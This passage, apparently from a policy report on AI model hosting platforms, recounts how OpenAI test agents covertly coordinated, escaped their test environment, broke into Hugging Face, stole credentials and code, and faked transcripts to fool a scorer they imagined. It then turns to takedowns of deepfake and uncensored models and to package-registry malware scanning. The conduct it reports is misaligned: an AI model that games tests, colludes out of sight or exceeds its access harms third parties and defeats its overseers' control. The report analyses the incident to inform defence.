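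Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, left one another messages in an internal store of software packages they could all reach. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

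Accounts differ on why the agents broke in. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary of its technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But their reasoning shows that they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help them fool the scoring program.

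The agents broke into Hugging Face to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't running. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

### What Hugging Face could observe, day by day

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The table gives the daily counts from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) and what the platform could have observed at the time.

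| Day in July | Actions | Main activity | What Hugging Face could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and taking over an outside machine | Little beyond requests for public files |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Looking for a way in | Use of leaked tokens, access requests, automated traffic |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading | A malicious dataset, commands on its own machines, stolen files in public repositories |
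| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network | Use of stolen credentials, an unfamiliar machine on its private network |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying source code, until access ended | Downloads of private code |

The total includes activity that Hugging Face couldn't see at the time, so it isn't a count of warnings the company missed. On Thursday the agents took over a testing application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. Hugging Face learned what had happened there only while responding to the attack, when its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs.

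On Friday morning an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them to the message board. The platform could have found them first, because it issues the tokens. It can search public files for them and cancel any it finds without knowing anything about the agents that might use them.

Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to restricted datasets, and a few of the requests succeeded. Hugging Face's automatic checks rejected some of the agents as bots because, according to Wijk and colleagues, their requests came from an OpenAI server. Hugging Face thus had a clue to the agents' source the day before the break-in, but requests from OpenAI's network are normal because OpenAI is a customer. The rejected agents started looking for other routes.

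The break-in began at 04:35 UTC on Saturday, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. It attacked Hugging Face itself, unlike the malicious files described in earlier sections, which attack the people who download them. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them, and three minutes after the upload one of its machines returned internal information, including credentials. The credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04.

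Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in. By 16:07 they were running commands inside Hugging Face's systems, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. One stolen credential gave them far more access than it should have because, noze reports, Hugging Face had mistakenly given its account excessive permissions. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code.

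The agents controlled part of this operation through Hugging Face. The compromised workers checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds and uploaded the results there. A worker that did this for a full day would make 17,280 requests, a pattern regular enough to search for. It would still be easy to overlook, because the requests went from Hugging Face's own machines to an ordinary page on its site.

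### When Hugging Face noticed

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack. According to noze, the company acknowledges in its timeline that staff or systems didn't raise the severity of these alerts as they should have, and that nobody connected the alerts in time. In its first public statement, however, Hugging Face said that an AI system that sorts security alerts had exposed the break-in by correlating signals. Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection late.

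Hugging Face said in its statement on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably on Monday. It cut off the agents' access that Monday, and the last action it recovered was at 14:14, almost 58 hours after the malicious dataset first exposed internal information. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

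The number of failed attempts made the attack noisier but also harder to recognise. In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's engineers explain that most actions failed and that the successful route was hidden among thousands of failures. A human intruder who wants to stay unnoticed usually avoids making so many attempts. These agents were able to make them, and a defender who investigated each suspicious event separately would have spent most of the weekend on dead ends.

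Hugging Face was also lucky. At about 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk's team doesn't know why, but suspects that some process at OpenAI ended the runs. Nothing suggests that Hugging Face caused it. The remaining agents still joined the company's private network and copied source code, but the attack was much smaller by the time anyone shut it down. On Monday, one of these agents mistook the error messages caused by the shutdown for signs of an overloaded server and decided to wait for it to recover.

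The known damage was limited. The agents read some search records and five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. They also opened a draft change to Hugging Face's source code but never merged it. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, datasets or Spaces, and the hashes of its published software packages matched the expected values.

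### Stolen files in public repositories

The agents used public repositories on Hugging Face to store their tools and the data they had stolen. HiddenLayer, which had exposed the fake privacy filter, came across two of these repositories during the attack. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes a catalogue of 544 objects, of which the company retrieved 510 without needing to log in. They included the source code of dozens of tools, command output and files copied from inside Hugging Face.

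The uploads ran from 17:01 on Saturday to 01:38 on Sunday, ending within minutes of when most of the agents stopped. They included platform tokens, a database credential with no expiry date, and a temporary key, valid for another three or four hours, to one of Hugging Face's cloud accounts. The agents had encrypted much of what they stole, but evidently not all of it. Anyone watching the repositories could have used the cloud key to enter Hugging Face's systems.

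This was probably Hugging Face's best chance to catch the attack by monitoring its public platform. The company can read every file in a public repository, and these files contained its own internal settings and live credentials. By Saturday evening, about a day and a half before the company cut off access, a search for those credentials would have found evidence of a break-in.

According to HiddenLayer, Hugging Face scanned all the files for malware by uploading them to VirusTotal, which goes further than the hash lookups described earlier. HiddenLayer doesn't say whether VirusTotal flagged any of them, and Hugging Face hasn't credited a malware scan with exposing the attack. A clean result would be unsurprising, because the agents had just written the tools and an encrypted archive of stolen data isn't malware.

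The scanning also left copies of the stolen material outside Hugging Face, where VirusTotal's paying subscribers can still download them. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected company and did not publish them. But a platform that sends files to an outside scanner should consider that some may hold secrets stolen from itself or its customers.

### How matching records identified the source

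When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. It thought the intruder might have been using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with none. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI had been in a better position to notice the problem, because the agents were running on its computers and it had recorded what they did. It had also received several warnings:

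- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- **27 June:** a security tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided not to stop the test.
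- **5 July:** after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later.

On 19 July, an alert showed that agents, including some running on a different internal model, were breaking into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert led investigators to trace part of the earlier activity to an account on an outside storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where they found Hugging Face credentials among the files.

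On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that Hugging Face said it had already done so, and that OpenAI then realised the two companies were investigating the same attack. According to OpenAI, two of the credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced during its response. Hugging Face had also come across the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account.

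The credentials were strong evidence of a connection, since two companies wouldn't hold the same long random strings by chance. They didn't prove that OpenAI's agents had stolen them, because the agents had left live credentials where anyone could copy them. The network name pointed to OpenAI more directly, and the same storage account had served both sets of activity. An innocent explanation for all three would be very hard to come up with.

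Hugging Face could see that someone was using its credentials, but OpenAI held the records that linked this activity to particular agents and a particular test. Tracing the activity was possible because OpenAI, which was running the agents, had kept its records and was willing to share what it found. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on rented machines, Hugging Face would have had nobody to compare records with. An inference platform that deletes every prompt and output might have been willing to help but would have had few records to search.

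OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July. Two days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's shorter account. OpenAI published a detailed report four weeks after that article.

### How reliable the evidence is

Most of what we know comes from the two companies involved, and OpenAI set the terms of the main outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal starting date, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the activity in May, the later break-in at OpenAI or the quality of OpenAI's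 own investigation. The detailed account of May therefore rests on OpenAI's logs, although several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators write that, apart from the removals they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

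A less obvious weakness is that the investigators had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which run to millions of words or word fragments. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about one in twenty of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident they would have.

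Some of the transcripts were also partly false. The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such substitutions. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer they imagined, not human investigators. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as one in which a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. More skilful falsification would be harder to find, so the true share may be higher.

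Hugging Face's evidence offers a partial check on this because it came from different sources. The company compared logs from the agents' outside base with records from its own systems, which the agents had less opportunity to falsify. Its reconstruction agrees with OpenAI's on the main sequence and the dates. The two differ on some details, such as when the agents gained full control of the machine at Modal, which Hugging Face puts more than seven hours earlier. Accounts of the leaked tokens found on 10 July also differ, with OpenAI counting 14 working ones and Wijk and colleagues mentioning only two.

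### Platforms as detectors and as targets

Hugging Face detected this attack and stopped what was left of it without help from OpenAI, but it was responding to a break-in on its own systems. There is no sign that it noticed agents in May, when they used the site much as customers do. A company's security team looks for intruders on its own machines, which is quite different from looking for misbehaving agents among millions of ordinary users.

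Checking hosted models wouldn't have helped either, because the model that drove most of the attack was never on Hugging Face and OpenAI had not released it anywhere. Repositories can examine only the models that people upload, and the agents that attack them may run on unreleased models. The company running the agents can catch them sooner. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of its agents' reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made in hindsight, but its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before Hugging Face could have.

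The case gives stronger evidence that hosting platforms are attractive targets. The agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it held material about their test. They found leaked tokens to get in with, free public storage for what they stole, and a service that automatically opened strangers' files. The tools they built went well beyond what they needed for the test. HiddenLayer found programs for listing everything in a cloud account and searching stored copies of hard drives, and judged that nothing in the files distinguished them from the toolkit of an attacker with much broader aims. An intruder who wanted to tamper with popular models or steal companies' private ones would also have had reason to start with Hugging Face.

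The break-in complicates proposals to give platforms a larger role in oversight. A scanner that opens each model to watch what it does has to run strangers' files, so the platform has to isolate it more strictly than Hugging Face isolated its dataset previews. Storing prompts would also increase the damage a break-in could do. The agents spent more than two days inside Hugging Face, and a similar break-in at a company that keeps prompts for 30 days could expose a month of customers' conversations.

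## What happens after a platform removes a model?

Removing a popular model seldom gets rid of it, because a takedown doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Removal can still reduce how many people find and use the model, particularly if the platform acts early and looks for copies.

### Measures short of removal

Platforms often try milder measures before removing a model. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), the company may show a high-risk model less often in its trending list and feeds, or ask the owner to restrict downloads or make the model private. Hugging Face also has a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which shows visitors a warning they can click through.

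Restricting downloads, or gating, usually requires people to accept the owner's terms and share their contact details before they can get the files. Gorwa and Veale point out that platforms don't verify those details, so the gate may be little more than "friction theatre". A stricter version admits only people on a list, as Hugging Face did for Llama 2 using email addresses that Meta supplied. But anyone with access can defeat a gate by sharing the files. Meta limited an earlier Llama model to researchers, and someone soon put it on BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users.

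Platforms can also use licence terms. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, forbid uses such as predicting who will commit crimes. They give a platform grounds to remove a derivative that openly breaks the terms, but they don't help it find someone who downloads the original and does so in private.

Measures like these mostly affect casual users. In 2018 GitHub began requiring people to log in before downloading a popular face-swapping program, which would stop only someone unwilling to open a free account. It seems to have dropped the requirement the following year. In the GPT-4chan dispute, Hugging Face's staff said they couldn't find any licence or gate that would limit the model to research.

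### From complaint to appeal

A complaint to Hugging Face goes through four stages:

1. **Complaint.** A user reports the repository and gives a reason. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. People can also email the company's safety team.
2. **Review.** The owner can reply in the discussion, and staff consider the case.
3. **Decision.** Staff can ask for changes, lower the model's ranking, add a warning tag, remove the model, or suspend or close the account. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes this list from the company's content policy.
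4. **Appeal.** The owner can send arguments and evidence to the legal team. ConductAtlas adds that the owner can also go to a certified outside body that settles disputes.

The policy sets no deadline for resolving an appeal. A woman who finds a model made to produce sexual images of her may not want to draw attention to it in the public discussion, so using the email address is probably better for her.

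Copyright complaints follow a separate procedure based on American law. The platform takes the material down, and the repository's owner can send a counter-notice. The complainant then has 14 business days to go to court, after which Hugging Face may restore the material, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. The counter-notice matters because, as GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* says, the platform usually can't know whether a complaint is mistaken.

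Gorwa and Veale describe a removal that GitHub reversed. In October 2020 the American recording industry's trade association demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. GitHub complied, but after a public outcry and legal advice it decided that the program didn't break any copy protection and restored it. It also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers in similar disputes. Many owners won't have such support, and anonymous developers may refuse to file a counter-notice because it requires their names.

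Mistaken complaints are common enough to matter. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million copyright requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that clearly wasn't the work in question, and nearly a third raised some doubt about their validity. Those requests concerned links to material such as films and music, so the error rate for models could be quite different.

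### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

A moderator can look at a picture that someone has complained about, but a model can produce millions of different pictures, and whether any of them are harmful depends on what its users ask for. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a platform could consider what the maker intended, what people have done with the model, or what they could do with it.

Suppose someone uploads an add-on that makes an image generator draw a particular actress, and says it is for fan art. The stated intention is harmless. Some users may be making pornography with it, but on their own computers, where the platform can't see them. If the platform instead judges the add-on by what it could do, it will have to remove nearly every model of a real person, including those people use for satire.

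Names and descriptions are the easiest evidence to check, but some are more informative than others. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched search terms including "undress", "teen" and "realistic". "Undress" is a strong clue to what a model is for, while "realistic" could describe almost any image generator.

In 2023, Civitai let users upload models of celebrities and models for making pornography, but banned sexual images of real people. Anyone could still download one of each and combine them to make such images. Human moderators checked new images from a model before they appeared on the site, but apparently only if the uploader had labelled the model as depicting a real person or a child. An uploader who planned to break the rules was unlikely to apply that label.

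GitHub has faced the same difficulty with hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, while criminals were already using those flaws. Security researchers objected because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available, so that others can study the flaw and test their defences. The removal was more contentious because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malware.

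The decision was much easier with DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. It had one obvious purpose, and GitHub quickly removed copies of it. But Gorwa and Veale still found several imitations on GitHub in autumn 2023, even though the rule was clear.

### The models of Xi Jinping singing

In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that imitated China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. One was called "XiJinPing_Singing", and another's name referred to Winnie the Pooh, a nickname Xi's critics use to mock him. Hugging Face published a partly redacted complaint about the first but none about the second, so outsiders can't tell who asked for the removals.

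According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a Hugging Face co-founder said the company removed one of the models because it served "political purposes", which the licence of the underlying voice software forbade, and because it impersonated someone without consent. But Hugging Face was still hosting similar models of Joe Biden, then the American president, and both reasons seem to apply to those too.

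As a result, users could mock only one of the two presidents. China had recently blocked Hugging Face, which raised the suspicion that the company was trying to please the Chinese government. There is no direct evidence of that, and the company may simply have acted on the models it received complaints about.

The case also shows a danger in letting licences determine what a platform removes. Hugging Face lets uploaders choose or write almost any licence, and its policy allows it to remove material that breaks its licence. A programmer who bans "political activities" in a licence can give the platform a reason to delete satire that is lawful in many countries. GitHub received a similar complaint in 2021, based on Chinese law, and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

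Hugging Face deleted the discussion pages along with the singing models. It had left the GPT-4chan page up after blocking the download, so people could still read the arguments on both sides. Keeping such a page takes little effort and makes it easier to notice when a platform treats similar models differently.

### Civitai's banned models reappear

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 downloadable models that imitate real people, the overwhelming majority on Civitai. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company banned such models in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 of them.

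Users began saving models before Civitai removed them. Civitai had announced the ban in advance to give the original uploaders a little time. This was fair to people about to lose their work, but it also helped anyone who wanted to copy other people's models. Hundreds of users organised on the chat service Discord, and some shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

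In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face. Their new pages had names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. The archivists built a separate website where users could look up a model by its old name, old address or hash and get a link to the new copy.

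Hugging Face's response was slow and incomplete. About a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still up. One, which made sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager, had been up for almost five months. Transformer sent the company a list of addresses. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed only some of the models and hadn't banned the few users who had uploaded most of them.

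We don't know how many of the 5,000 models Hugging Face eventually removed, but later research suggests that the archive survived in some form. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined sexual image models that users shared on 4chan and found that 98.7% came through a single public archive of models removed from other sites. Of the models shared through that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original platform at least once and were still available elsewhere.

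The 63% figure isn't a survival rate for all deleted models, because the study started with models that people were still sharing and so missed any that had vanished completely. The July 2025 figures suggest a lower rate, since the 5,000 models on Hugging Face were at most a tenth of those that Civitai deleted. However, the archivists may have saved the most popular models first, and they may have stored others elsewhere.

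### Recognising a model that comes back

Hugging Face could have found many of these copies itself. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and Hugging Face already computes hashes to check uploads against VirusTotal. Renaming a file or its page doesn't change the file's hash, so comparing hashes would have caught every exact copy. 404 Media located models by entering the researchers' data into the archivists' website.

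Social media companies have long used a similar method to block known images and videos, but their hashes tolerate small changes. A program might shrink a picture, record its pattern of light and dark as 64 ones and zeros, and treat two pictures as the same if only a few of those digits differ. Resizing a picture changes few of the digits. After the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, Facebook said that it removed about 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. The remaining copies, nearly 300,000, were posted before Facebook removed them.

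The hashes used for model files match only exact copies, so changing a single weight prevents a match, even if the pictures the model generates look identical. Compressing the model changes almost all the weights, so a list of the original files' hashes won't match any compressed copies.

With the add-ons called LoRA adapters, which make up much of the Civitai archive, an uploader can change nearly every number without affecting the model at all. A LoRA stores its changes to the original model as two small tables of numbers, A and B, and the software multiplies them together. Doubling every number in A and halving every number in B leaves the product the same:

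(2A) × (B/2) = A × B

The file would have a completely new hash but make exactly the same pictures.

A platform could get around this trick by comparing the products instead of the files. Suppose an uploader also adds random noise about 1% as large as the LoRA's own changes. If we treat the two versions as arrows, as in the ancestry test described earlier, the cosine of the angle between them will be about 0.99995. It would normally be far lower for two unrelated LoRAs. The platform would need to keep the removed weights or a summary of them, and further training or merging could still disguise a copy. But most people who re-upload a file won't try to disguise it, so even exact matching seems well worth doing.

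### Counting uncensored models

People copy uncensored language models even more systematically. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of those models, an average of 2.4 each. If Hugging Face deleted only the originals, all the copies would remain.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a quite different total of 11,598 uncensored models on the platform, even though the team finished collecting data eight months before 10a Labs did. The table shows that much of the difference comes from what each team counted.

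| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Models counted | Those without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | Those from which someone had removed safeguards |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other models | 2,951 | 4,018 (3,471 originals and 547 merged models) |
| Total models | 11,598 | 12,182 |

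The count of 11,598 therefore includes copies, which the count of 3,471 leaves out. Lin and colleagues also counted general-purpose models that their developers had never trained to refuse requests. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads, so the study's download figures don't measure demand for crime tools. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a third count, of more than 6,500 models in July 2026, but it includes only those with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

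None of these counts is exact. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the repositories and didn't have people check its accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had identified as uncensored. On average, these answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for the 22 ordinary models they tested. The "uncensored" group evidently includes models that still refuse a fair number of requests.

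Lin and colleagues also found that 16.5% of their models had the "Not For All Audiences" tag. They took the tag to mean that Hugging Face had identified a violation, but owners can add it themselves, so the figure doesn't show how many models the company had reviewed. It also isn't clear that uncensored models as a group break the rules. Lin and colleagues say they do, but the August 2023 policy that Gorwa and Veale reproduce bans particular harms, such as malware and sexual images made without consent, and doesn't mention removing safeguards.

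If Hugging Face wanted to act against these models, it could start with the copies. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, while the originals came from at least 1,055 accounts. One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from the platform along with its 936 copies, though 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it. The report says that these models persist elsewhere but gives no count.

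Closing such accounts would also remove unrelated models. RichardErkhov, another of the three, has published more than 26,000 models, and most have nothing to do with removing safeguards. It would make more sense to remove only the uncensored copies.

New models would also replace the old ones fairly quickly. In November 2025 people began using Heretic, a free program that removes a model's safeguards with a single command. People went from producing about 89 originals a month to about 338. At that rate, they could replace all 3,471 originals in a little over ten months, as long as they could still download ordinary models to start from.

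### Copies out of the platform's reach

Many models already have copies on other sites. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms and found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of them. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope 1,670. These platforms had copied the models from Hugging Face, but nothing suggests that they would automatically remove a model if Hugging Face did. Platforms could at least send each other lists of the models they remove. When the researchers shared their findings, OpenCSG and another platform, WiseModel, promised to use the findings to improve their services.

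Software developers often get uncensored models from sources other than Hugging Face. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, a program that downloads models from its own library and runs them on the user's computer, while 14% mentioned downloading from Hugging Face. Removing a model from Hugging Face wouldn't remove the version in Ollama's library.

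Others avoid hosting platforms entirely. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who says one admired maker of sexual image models shares them only by torrent "because he is American", presumably to avoid legal trouble. Gorwa and Veale mention Shoggoth, a 2023 model marketplace with no central operator, which its makers designed to prevent takedowns.

A model that someone runs at home is the hardest to reach, because the platform has no account to close. About 41% of the uncensored models in 10a Labs' collection have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on many laptops and gaming computers. Lin and colleagues found criminals on underground forums teaching one another to run models this way. One shared a script for building a private "DarkGPT" and recommended four uncensored models for it.

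Businesses that run copies for paying customers are easier to find. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that used uncensored models, including Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service that had renamed its models to hide their origin. Removing the originals from Hugging Face wouldn't affect Muah.AI's copies. But a website needs a hosting company and a way to take payments, and the Civitai ban shows how much influence payment companies can have.

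### What delay and lost visibility are worth

Research on social media suggests that a ban can help even when some users move elsewhere. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful forums. Many of the forums' users left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. But *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed et al., 2021) found that people suspended from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic after moving to Gab, a site with looser rules, though their potential audience was smaller.

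Users may have made a similar move after Civitai's ban. *It Takes a Forum* found that 4chan users shared more models and tools for making sexual images in July and August 2025, about two months after the ban. The increase was brief, and the researchers call it only possible evidence of a move from Civitai.

If a single copy of a removed model survives, it works as well as the original, which is not true of a hateful forum. But removal usually makes the model harder to find. Civitai showed sample pictures from every model, so visitors could quickly see what each one did. On Hugging Face, the same models had blank names and were hard to find without the archivists' website. A teenager who wanted a fake nude of a classmate might not know where to look, though regular members of that community would.

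Suppose a model gets 1,000 downloads a day. If the platform removes it after 10 days, and hidden copies then get 100 downloads a day, people will have downloaded it 24,000 times by day 150. If the platform leaves it up, the total will be 150,000. The 100 is a guess, but removal on day 10 would prevent most of the downloads even if the true figure were several times higher. Waiting until day 150 to remove it, roughly as long as the model of the young actress stayed up, would prevent none of them.

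How much removing a model helps depends on the harm. If fewer people get a tool for making fake nudes, there may be fewer victims, so cutting downloads by 84% would be an achievement. But a capable criminal group needs only one copy of an uncensored model and will probably find it. Delaying the group may still be useful if it gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit, but the platform shouldn't assume it has stopped the attackers.

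Removal is most effective when people use a model through the platform itself. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the campaign group AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face in July 2026, and that seven would undress a woman when given a plain request. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) adds that these tools were browser-based Spaces and that France's commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities. Closing such a Space would take the tool away from everyone who doesn't know how to run a model, and Hugging Face wouldn't have to find copies of the weights.

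## What do software package registries show about stopping malicious uploads?

A package registry is a public store of reusable software. Two of the largest are npm, for the programming language JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Both have dealt with malicious uploads for about a decade, and they now often remove a hijacked package within hours. A popular package can still be downloaded 100,000 times before it is removed. Many of the registries' methods would work against malicious files in a model repository, but they would be less effective against backdoors and almost useless against uncensored models.

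### How packages reach users

A developer who wants her web page to mix colours will usually install someone else's package to do it. That package may depend on others, which the installer fetches automatically, so she may end up running code from dozens of strangers. Companies also rebuild their software automatically many times a day, fetching the packages each time. Unless a developer has "pinned" a particular version of a package, the installer normally takes the newest. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that npm has 3.57 million packages and 7.09 billion downloads a week.

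Package registries are about as open to uploads as Hugging Face. Anyone with an npm account can publish a package immediately, as *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) explains. PyPI reported more than 130,000 new projects in 2025. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, with help from a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

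Package registries are the closest precedent for model repositories because they have open uploads, automatic downloads and very few staff. A package can also run code as soon as someone installs it, much as a pickle file can when someone opens it. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that most attacks on PyPI users happen at installation.

### Scanning and false alarms

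PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and switched it off two years later because it raised too many false alarms. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed two PyPI maintainers and an academic who studies malicious packages, and learned that an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. Administrators were already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, so at a minute each, real malware took up all of that time.

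Registry administrators considered even a 0.01% false positive rate too high. With 20,000 new releases a week, that rate would produce only two false alarms, but nobody had time to review them. The existing scanners that Vu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. At 15%, someone would have had to spend 50 hours a week dismissing false alarms.

Scanners have improved a lot since then. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for PyPI's staff and run on 91,949 packages over 37 days. It flagged an average of 2.48 malicious packages and 2.18 harmless ones a day. That is about 15 false alarms a week, which would have been too many for the volunteers of 2022 but should be manageable for a full-time engineer.

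*MalGuard* (2025) describes a scanner that flagged 144 of 64,348 uploads, and 113 of those flagged were malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were people's test files, and six were pranks, including a package that displays "Crazy Thursday". The paper does not show how much malware the scanner missed, and scanners that rarely raise false alarms usually miss more.

Malicious uploads also seem to be more common on PyPI than on model repositories, so a larger share of a scanner's alarms will be real. MalGuard found about one malicious upload in every 570 on PyPI, while ModelShield found about one malicious model in every 2,600 on Hugging Face.

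npm, which GitHub owns, scans every version of every package. According to GitHub, people publish more than 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. A person checks each alarm before npm acts, because a false positive rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

### Reports, quarantine and removal

Vu and colleagues concluded that the malware detection that worked at PyPI came from outside security researchers, who scan the registry for their own reasons and report what they find. In 2024 PyPI gave users a button for reporting malware, and in 2025 it processed more than 2,000 reports. Staff dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day.

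PyPI can also quarantine a project, which blocks all downloads while staff investigate. Staff can lift the quarantine later, so a legitimate project quarantined by mistake loses only some hours of downloads. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from people with a good record, and it quarantines a project automatically once the reports carry enough weight. Automatic quarantine suits a registry with few staff because it works while they are asleep.

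Removing a package from PyPI doesn't remove it from mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other organisations run. Mirrors pick up new packages quickly, but PyPI doesn't formally notify them when it removes one. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that more than 1,000 malicious packages were still on mirrors in May 2024.

### Making accounts harder to hijack

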